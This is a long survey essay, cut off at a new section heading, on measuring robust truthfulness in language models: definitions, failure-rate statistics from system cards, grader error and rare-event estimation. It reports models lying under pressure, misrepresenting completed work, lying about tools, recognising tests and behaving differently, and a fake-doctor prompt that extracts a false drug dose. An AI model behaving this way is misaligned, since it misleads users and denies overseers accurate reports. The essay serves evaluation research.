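# Robust truthfulness in language models: ordinary failure rates, distribution shift and adversarial attack

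## Truthfulness, honesty and the three senses of robustness

A language model is a program that produces text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Language models state falsehoods partly because of how they are trained. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. That writing contains errors, and a model that imitates it well reproduces them. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Developers may then reward responses that people approve of, but people do not reliably penalise falsehoods that are appealing or hard to check. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued from this in *Truthful AI* (2021) that neither kind of training is likely to produce truthful systems by default.

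Researchers have meant three different things by robust truthfulness: that a model rarely states falsehoods in ordinary use, that it stays truthful when its inputs change, or that it stays truthful when someone is trying to make it fail. A model can have one of these properties without another.

### Truthful and honest

For Evans and colleagues, a truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes, and an honest system asserts only what it believes. In the strictest form, for every statement S:

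- truthful: if the model states S, then S is true
- honest: if the model states S, then the model believes S

In a call for research proposals on the subject, Evans used two examples to distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A model that believes the Earth is flat, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

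An honest model with only true beliefs would be truthful, so an honest model's falsehoods must come from false beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) traces such honest mistakes to missing information and an inaccurate understanding of the world. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, in which the model states a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, in which it misreports what it believes.

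Researchers dispute whether language models believe anything. Experimenters avoid the dispute by measuring elicited belief, which is what a model says is true when asked neutrally. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked each model neutral questions several times, checked that the answers agreed, and compared them with what the model said when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power had more accurate elicited beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). A good score on factual questions is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

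Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI for two reasons. First, a third party can check a statement against the world without determining what the system believes. Second, a rule that demands only honesty allows what they call strategic delusion, in which a system that gains by saying something false complies by coming to believe it.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that the loophole comes from too narrow a notion of honesty. In their view, an honest act gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker's cooperation. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the Earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector and learn its secrets. He says what he believes at the meeting, but he took the pill to deceive the society, which an agent that always acted honestly would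 not have done. They also argue that a truthful answer can be dishonest. In their example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true but suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she went on a date with him the night before.

Mary's answer shows a real gap, which Evans and colleagues knowingly left open. They use "broad truthfulness" for a wider ideal that also rules out true but misleading statements, but they chose the narrower target of avoiding falsehoods because it is easier to specify and check. That seems the right choice for measuring failure rates, as long as nobody takes a low rate to mean that a model never misleads.

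The vocabulary is not settled either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the document in which the company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. It uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what the model believes, which is honesty in the terms above.

### Negligent falsehoods

An AI system cannot be perfectly truthful, and the grader (the person or model that decides whether an output is true) does not know everything either. Evans and colleagues therefore base their standard on avoiding negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have known this.

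Suppose patients and nurses ask a medical assistant for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, which is 4 grams for a healthy adult. If the assistant has access to the manufacturer's leaflet and answers 6 grams, the falsehood is negligent. If it answers 4 grams, and a month later the regulator lowers the limit based on evidence that nobody had at the time, the error is blameless. The case is harder if a patient needs a lower limit because of kidney disease, but the hospital never connected the assistant to the patient's records. Evans and colleagues suggest holding a developer or owner responsible for information they should reasonably have supplied.

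Feasibility depends on what AI of the day can do rather than on the ability of the particular system, since a company could otherwise excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak one. In the procedure Evans and colleagues sketch, graders and a panel of contemporary AI systems each score a statement's accuracy between 0 and 1, and the statement counts as negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. As the panel improves, errors that were once blameless become negligent, so two models from different years with the same failure rate may have met quite different standards.

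Evans and colleagues let the threshold for "unacceptably" likely vary with context, and an example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues shows why it should. Norma has read the weather report and believes that it will not rain. She can honestly say so to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a short walk. She should not say so, at least without a hedge, to someone planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, although her evidence is the same in both cases. A question about a drug dose is more like the hike, since a wrong answer could be dangerous.

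### Hilton's three senses and two targets

In his January 2022 post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, proposed building truthful language models as practice for the larger problem of making far more capable AI do what people intend. The post lists the three senses of robustness: a low failure rate on the kind of inputs the model was trained on, robustness to distribution shift, and adversarial robustness. Distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives differ from those it was trained or tested on, but nobody has chosen them to make it fail. Adversarial robustness means staying truthful on inputs chosen by someone who wants the model to fail.

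Hilton asks for this robustness only against negligent falsehoods, because anyone can make a model say something false by probing the limits of its knowledge. Every model knows a finite amount, and beyond that are questions on which all the available evidence points to the wrong answer. A patient questioner who keeps moving towards obscure topics will eventually find one. If any falsehood counted as a failure, even the best model would fail, and the result would depend more on the questioner's patience than on the model. If only negligent falsehoods count, the attacker has to make the model assert something it could have known to doubt. A better response was always available, either the right answer or abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know), so zero failures is at least a coherent goal.

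One drawback, which Hilton acknowledges, is that "negligent" is vaguer than "false". He was content to work on falsehoods that are plausibly negligent and to rely on reasonable judgement when measuring progress.

The post imagines a text assistant that expresses uncertainty where it should, and sets two targets for the claims that it does not hedge:

- in ordinary use, 99.9% of claims are not negligent falsehoods
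- 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system cannot get it to state a negligent falsehood in 10 back-and-forth messages

Hilton called the numbers indicative and open to revision. They are more demanding than they look, especially the second. Suppose that each of ten replies contains five claims, and that each claim independently has the permitted one-in-a-thousand chance of being a negligent falsehood. Then about 5% of ordinary ten-message conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The second target allows only 10% of researchers who actively try to elicit one to succeed, about twice the accidental rate. Real errors cluster on hard topics, which changes the arithmetic, but a model that only just met the first target would have very little margin for meeting the second.

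The second target also contains a rough threat model, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Hilton's attacker wants to elicit any negligent falsehood, has no special knowledge of the system, and controls only the user's messages, with a limit of ten. Evans considers attackers with more access, who might poison the training data or the documents that a model looks up. A model could meet Hilton's target and still have no defence against these attackers.

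There is no target for distribution shift. Evans and colleagues describe how a model trained mainly on scholarly questions about politics may fail on wild Twitter debates or number theory. A commenter on Hilton's post doubted that resistance to today's malicious users would carry over to a world with much more technology, and thought the two problems might need very different solutions. Hilton replied that he meant his proposed method, adversarial training, to cover such cases too. Developers would search for tasks that make the model produce negligent falsehoods, then train it to do better on them.

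### One assistant, three tests

A little notation keeps the senses apart. Let x be everything that reaches the model in one conversation, including any documents it looks up. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's replies contain at least one negligent falsehood. Then:

- **R(D)**, ordinary failure, is the average of p(x) over D, the inputs that the model receives in normal use, weighted by how often each occurs. D is also called the deployment distribution.
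- **R(D′)**, failure under shift, is the same average over a changed distribution D′.
- **W(A)**, adversarial failure, is the highest value of p(x) for any x in A, the set of inputs that an attacker can reach under a given threat model.

All three are failure rates per conversation, whereas Hilton's 99.9% is a rate per claim. His second target combines average-case and worst-case measurement, because it averages over attackers who each look for the worst input they can find in ten messages. It therefore measures how easily people find the model's weak points, but not how bad the weakest point is.

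Suppose, using invented figures, that the medical assistant has 10,000 ordinary conversations, nearly all about healthy adults, and states a negligent falsehood in 5 of them, so R(D) is about 0.05% and it passes the first test. The hospital then opens it to the children's ward, where the right dose depends on body weight. Nobody on the ward wants it to fail, but it reasons from the adult limit and states a negligent falsehood in 400 of 10,000 conversations. R(D′) is therefore about 4%, and the assistant fails the second test.

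Suppose the developers fix the assistant's errors about children's doses, bringing R(D′) down to 0.05% as well. A user then claims to be a doctor, says that the regulator raised the adult limit to 8 grams last week, and asks for a one-line confirmation, which the assistant gives. If this message gets the false confirmation every time, W(A) is 1, although both averages are still 0.05%. The case is plausible because Anthropic uses a doctor asking about maximum medication doses as its example of a claim that can make a borderline request legitimate, and warns that people sometimes make such claims to manipulate the model.

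If an attacker can send anything that an ordinary user can, W(A) is at least as high as the ordinary failure rate, because the maximum of p(x) over a set is never below an average over inputs from that set. An assistant can still pass an adversarial test and fail an ordinary one, because no tester tries every input in A. For example, testers who only pose as doctors may find that the assistant holds to the official limit every time, even though it confuses milligrams with millilitres in one ordinary conversation out of a hundred. W(A) is then at least 1%, but the testers missed it because they didn't try the inputs that cause the confusion.

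### When a correction counts

Evans and colleagues used the phrase "robustly truthful" before Hilton's post, with a less strict meaning. A robustly truthful system, in their sense, rarely states negligent falsehoods and withdraws or corrects them after follow-up questioning. They doubted that any system built like current ones could avoid negligent falsehoods on every input, since such systems behave erratically on some. Even in the worst case, though, a system might still have the weaker property of never lying to conceal an earlier mistake. To test for this, an automated questioner would follow up each falsehood and check whether the system defends it or admits the mistake. Evans would like models to stay truthful on any well-formed input that a human might produce, but he also thinks it too strict to forbid every false statement, since a newly coined word could cause a model to make one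 through no fault of its own. Models could instead be required to correct errors quickly once someone points them out.

In the notation, this replaces p(x) with a smaller quantity, c(x), the probability that the replies contain a negligent falsehood that the model does not take back under questioning. For example, a nurse is told "6 grams", asks what the leaflet says and is then told "4 grams, I was wrong". This is a success by the standard of Evans and colleagues but a failure by Hilton's second target, because the assistant stated the falsehood. A patient who was given the same first answer and never questioned it would take the 6 grams.

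Evans and colleagues recommend making a habit of asking the model questions. Someone who needs precise medical information can ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, which helps if the model's errors are somewhat independent. But one false belief about the dose limit could produce consistent wrong answers about tablets, hours and grams. A model can also score well on c(x) by backing down whenever anyone objects, so a test of corrections has to include challenges to true statements.

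### Hard cases

Any failure rate depends on a prior decision about which outputs count as failures, and some common kinds of output are awkward.

Fiction is the easiest case. Read literally, a novel is full of falsehoods, but Evans and colleagues hold that a caveat at the start changes what the later sentences claim. The caveat's effect is temporary, so it doesn't excuse a falsehood told a week later. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not direct statements of the speaker's views. A fictional pharmacist can recommend 8 grams, but if the user then steps outside the story and asks whether that dose is really safe, it is a failure for the model to say yes.

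The sources disagree about whether a model lies when it writes a persuasive essay on request. Under Anthropic's rule it does not, because the person who asked knows that the essay need not reflect the model's views. Whether the model should help is then a question about harm. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play from their benchmark but included texts such as press statements and grant proposals, where they count a false claim as a lie if it contradicts the model's elicited belief. They are concerned about the eventual reader, who did not make the request. An essay for the painkiller's manufacturer claiming that 8 grams is safe could thus pass Anthropic's standard and fail Ren and colleagues' standard. The reader's perspective seems better for counting negligent falsehoods, since Evans and colleagues interpret a statement by how its listeners are likely to understand it.

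Evans and colleagues are lenient about hedged claims. They would let a model say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They are less lenient about a bare probability, because "exactly 72% likely" can convey great confidence. One way to abuse this leniency is to hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect that to irritate users, which would push developers to avoid it. Hilton limits hedging in the specification itself, under which the assistant should not typically hedge claims that most people would find it unreasonable to hedge. Even so, the answer "the limit may be around 6 grams, but check the leaflet" falls outside his two targets and could still hurt someone.

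Sometimes a question contains a falsehood. A patient writes, "Since the limit is 8 grams, can I take two more tablets?" A plain "yes" endorses the wrong limit without stating it, so a grader who checks only explicit statements will miss the error. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

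Experts can also agree on something false. Evans would still be inclined to call a model truthful if it repeated an expert consensus that turned out to be wrong, and the definition of negligence supports this judgment when no AI system could feasibly have known better. A model that correctly rejects a mistaken consensus is harder to deal with, because it will look wrong to a grader who accepts that consensus. Evans and colleagues would protect such dissent when it comes with suitable caveats, and would keep many verdicts provisional so that graders can reverse them. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. But the fake doctor also claims that the official limit is out of date. An assistant could resist that attack by never departing from the leaflet, but it would then repeat the leaflet's errors. If it lets evidence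 change its answer, it has to distinguish real evidence from a story typed into a chat window.

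## A low failure rate on ordinary inputs

The ordinary failure rate, R(D), is the easiest of the three quantities to measure because it is an average that can be estimated from a random sample. But published rates for a single model can differ widely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers got 4.5% of its claims wrong in one test and 40% of its answers wrong in another. The tests used different questions, and only the first let the model search the web.

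### What a failure rate counts

To measure a failure rate, testers choose a unit (a claim, a response or a conversation), sample N units from some distribution of inputs, and have a grader mark each one as a failure or not. The rate is the number of failures divided by N. It is hard to interpret unless the testers state the unit, the distribution and the grader.

The unit alone can change the figure greatly. If each claim has probability q of being a negligent falsehood, independently of the others, then a text with k claims contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.1%, the rate that Hilton's first target permits:

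- a response of 8 claims contains a negligent falsehood about 0.8% of the time
- a conversation of 80 claims contains one about 7.7% of the time

But real errors cluster. If they always came in groups of four, 0.1% of claims would still be wrong, but only about 2% of 80-claim conversations would contain an error. Converting a rate per claim into a rate per conversation therefore requires knowing how errors cluster.

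The two rates can also change by different amounts from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. For example, if the error rate per claim fell from 10% to 7.7% while the number of claims per response rose from 10 to 13, each response would still contain one error on average, and about 65% of responses would still contain at least one.

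Someone who acts on an answer mainly needs to know whether it contains a serious error, so the error rate per response is more useful to them than the rate per claim. But a developer can lower the rate per response by making the model say less, and can lower the rate per claim by making it add safe, obvious claims. It therefore helps to report the number of correct claims as well.

### Rates on ordinary ChatGPT traffic

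For GPT-5, OpenAI did report all three. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. The grader was a language model, also with web access, that looked for minor and major errors in each response. OpenAI gave these results for two GPT-5 models and the models they replaced:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
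|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (predecessor of gpt-5-thinking) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (predecessor of gpt-5-main) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is large, and the number of correct claims hardly fell, so the improvement did not come mainly from saying less. For gpt-5-main, shorter answers probably explain part of the gain. Judging by the figures, it made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o.

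If gpt-5-thinking's errors had been independent, about 29% of its responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor, clustered in a few responses, or both.

The best rate per claim in the table is still 45 times Hilton's 0.1%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI included minor errors and did not exclude hedged claims. It also counted errors that were not negligent, though this probably matters less because the grader found the errors by searching the web, which the models could also have done.

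OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, under 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. The news site Aigazine reports overall error rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2, against 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5. In August, GPT-5's rates had been 4.5% and 4.8%. If these figures are right, GPT-5's error rate per claim fell by three quarters between the two tests, while its rate per response rose by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the version of the model could explain this discrepancy, which makes it unsafe to compare figures from different cards, though comparisons within one card are more reliable.

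OpenAI also measures how often a model's response misrepresents its reasoning or actions, which it calls deception. This is closer to a measure of honesty than of truthfulness. A language model monitor reads the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before replying) and compares it with the reply. On representative traffic, the monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI then reported 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so the rate has not fallen with every release.

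Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give a more detailed breakdown for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT, their graders found:

- fabricated facts in 322
- misrepresentation of completed work in 259
- concealed uncertainty in 247
- lies about tools in 207

Because one reply can fall into several categories, the four together affect between 0.3% of replies, if they overlap completely, and 1.0%, if they never overlap. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files. Some of the excluded uses, such as work on long documents, may have quite different error rates.

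### Forecasts before release, and the newest models

In that study, Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to forecast such rates before a model is released. They took recent conversations, stripped of identifying details, and removed the old model's last reply from each. They then had the new model write a replacement and graded it. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic.

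OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 322. Their largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

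OpenAI has used this method for its later models, with mixed results for truthfulness. It found some kinds of deception more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had caused false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not consider the increases it saw especially risky, because fabricated facts remained very rare and the grader for that category was imprecise.

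The factuality results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come only from conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 on these conversations, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in production. This is good evidence that the newer models are improving, but no published figure for Astra is comparable to the 4.5% for GPT-5.

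### Hard prompts and closed-book tests

Testers often choose prompts because earlier models failed on them. This makes differences between models easier to see with a small sample, but it greatly inflates the failure rate. Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of its responses to difficult prompts, compared with 0.039% of its replies in production.

A model can also improve on ordinary traffic while getting worse on hard prompts. Deception in production fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on coding tasks designed to be impossible. When OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed and required a strict output format, the share of deceptive answers rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was prioritizing the formatting instruction. When told to output only an integer, it output one instead of pointing out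 that there was no image.

Williams and colleagues tested how well difficult prompts predict changes in the rates of different categories of forbidden content in production. In 13 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about what chance would give, while simulated deployment predicted it in 12. The GPT-5.2 results suggest that the same might hold for falsehoods, but they don't guarantee it.

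Models may also recognise hand-made tests and behave differently on them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from every traditional test they tried.

The results for GPT-6 Astra need the same caution. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the ratios may not carry over to ordinary use.

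Closed-book tests, in which the model can't look anything up, are even less like ordinary use. The 40% error rate for gpt-5-thinking comes from SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions, run without web access. A model with a search tool could look up the answers. Most ordinary claims are also easier than test questions, because testers have no use for a test that every model passes. Closed-book tests are still informative about products without a search tool and about whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

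AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, focuses on that second question. It covers a wide range of topics and rewards a model for admitting uncertainty rather than guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 89%. GPT-5.4 was therefore wrong on about 44% of all questions and abstained on most of the other 6%.

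This measure can rank models in the opposite order to the rate of false answers. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, gets 9% wrong and abstains on 1%. Its hallucination rate is 90%. A second model answers 20% correctly, gets 40% wrong and abstains on 40%, so its hallucination rate is 50%. The second model is better at abstaining when it does not know, but it gives more than four times as many false answers.

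### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that testers check n independent claims and find no falsehoods. They cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) for small p. Setting this to 5% gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n:

- to show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 clean claims
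- to show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million

A model that only just meets a target will almost always fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly 0.1%, it has only a 5% chance of making 3,000 claims without a falsehood. It needs a true rate of about 0.0035%, nearly thirty times lower, to have a 90% chance of passing. Testers can allow one failure, but the upper bound is then about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 claims to show a rate below 0.1%.

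Claims in the same response are not independent, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them were 0.3, 3,000 claims from 375 responses (eight per response) would give only as much information as about 970 independent claims (3,000 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.3). It is safer to sample one claim from each conversation, or to count whole conversations.

Sample size limits the failure rates that even a company with OpenAI's traffic can measure. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, a misbehaviour as common as 1 in 233,000 would probably appear at least once. But they assumed their search would reliably notice only misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the lowest rate they could rule out to about 1 in 35,000. For known kinds of misbehaviour,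 OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### When the grader is wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that the grader never errs. Suppose it misjudges 1% of true claims and 1% of false ones, and that a model makes 100,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The grader catches 99 of the false claims, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 true ones. The measured failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 91% of the flagged claims are true. A model with no false claims would score 1.0%, and a model with 200 would score 1.2%.

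In principle the testers can correct for this. If the grader flags a share f of true claims and misses a share s of false ones, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − s)

But f has to be known very precisely. In the example, believing that f is 0.9% instead of 1% would double the estimated rate, and believing that it is 1.1% would reduce the estimate to zero. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 claims known for certain to be true. Having careful people recheck only the 1,098 flagged claims would take much less work and would identify 99 of the 100 falsehoods. Rechecking would not find the falsehoods that the grader misses, though, so s still matters.

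Actual graders are much less accurate than this one. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that human judgement is not a reliable standard for checking the grader. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it acknowledged that the models it uses to detect errors may make errors themselves.

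On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the conversations the deception monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall). Precision depends on how common deception is in the set, so the 81% may not hold for ordinary traffic. If the recall holds, a flagged rate of 2.1% means that gpt-5-thinking's true deception rate was at most 2.5% (2.1 divided by 0.84). It could be much lower, because an unknown share of the flags are false alarms.

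The published failure rates of several per cent are therefore probably meaningful, and large differences between models on the same test are even more trustworthy. Showing that a model had reached 0.1% would require much better graders than those OpenAI has described.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge this gap by learning more from each query. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that nearly always gets a good answer may get a bad one once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger sample:

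1. Sample m queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. This can mean generating many answers, or reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular bad answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the upper tail of many distributions is nearly straight on this scale.
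5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth worst has p = 0.01% and the worst has p = 0.1%. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 queries, or p ≈ 0.6%, and once more gives 3.9 for the worst of 100,000, or p ≈ 2%.

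The same line gives an estimate of the chance that at least one of n answers fails, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that answer i fails. This can be high even if each answer is unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on dangerous instructions rather than falsehoods. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), though 72% were within a factor of ten. The simpler method was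 off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence, and their method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

The advantage was larger for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The typical error was a factor of 6 or 7, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. A slight error in modeling the extreme tail can greatly distort the estimate of how often extreme values occur.

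These estimates are useful for judging the order of magnitude, but they could not be used to certify that a model meets a precise target. Each forecast depends on only ten data points. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and they assumed that deployment queries came from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. For falsehoods, grader error would again be a problem. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of true answers, a query that the model always answers truthfully would appear to have an elicitation probability of 1%, and the ten highest scores might then mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

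Generating enough answers to measure a tiny p also takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where failures are common and then correcting for the difference. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from that version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one. An answer that is 1,000 times less likely from the original gets a weight of one thousandth. The same approach might work for falsehoods, using a version of the model that states them more often.

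Sometimes an output is rare because few inputs lead to it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this case in small language models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). It compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs.

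One way to estimate a rare failure rate is importance sampling over inputs. Suppose that one conversation in a million concerns a particular combination of drugs, and that a medical AI assistant gets half of these wrong. Its overall failure rate from this cause is one in 2 million. Testers could build a sample of 1,000 conversations in which one in ten concerns the combination, find about 50 failures, and give each a weight of 1/100,000 to undo the oversampling. This gives the correct rate (50 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.0000005), whereas ordinary sampling would need about 6 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one failure. But testers have to find the combination first, and if they miss another dangerous one, the estimate will usually be too low.

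The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding any failures. Wu and Hilton run ordinary inputs through the model, record its scores for possible next tokens, fit a probability distribution to those scores, and use it to estimate how often the rare token would score highest. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up from July 2026, considers probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and identifies a source of bias in one extrapolation method. The method splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs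 did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only ensures that they are uncorrelated. If large values of one part tend to occur with particular values of the other, many combinations will be unrealistic and the estimate will be wrong.

These techniques are still far from giving a failure rate for a chat assistant. A negligent falsehood is harder to recognise than a single token because it can take any number of forms, so detecting it requires a grader. Wu and Hilton pursue these techniques because distribution shift can make the inputs that cause a rare failure much more common, so even a one-in-a-billion error can become harmful.

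### Why models keep guessing

Many ordinary falsehoods are guesses that the model could have avoided by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who select and train models for high scores will get models that guess.

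Results in the GPT-5 system card illustrate the incentive. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, so it abstained on about 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on about 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

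The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and not answering scores 0. A model that is right with probability c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) if it answers, which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

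The main reply is that test scores are not the only incentive to guess. Customers may prefer an assistant that always answers to one that often declines to answer, especially if they cannot tell which answers are wrong. Penalizing wrong answers also works only if the model can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. The AA-Omniscience benchmark already rewards abstention, but GPT-5.4 still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

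This reply seems right about the limits of the remedy, but it does not show that guessing is unavoidable. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about two thirds fewer false answers and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower, so the older model's extra guesses were rarely right. Customers might not accept an assistant that declines half of such questions, though one with a search tool would seldom need to.

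## Truthfulness when the inputs change

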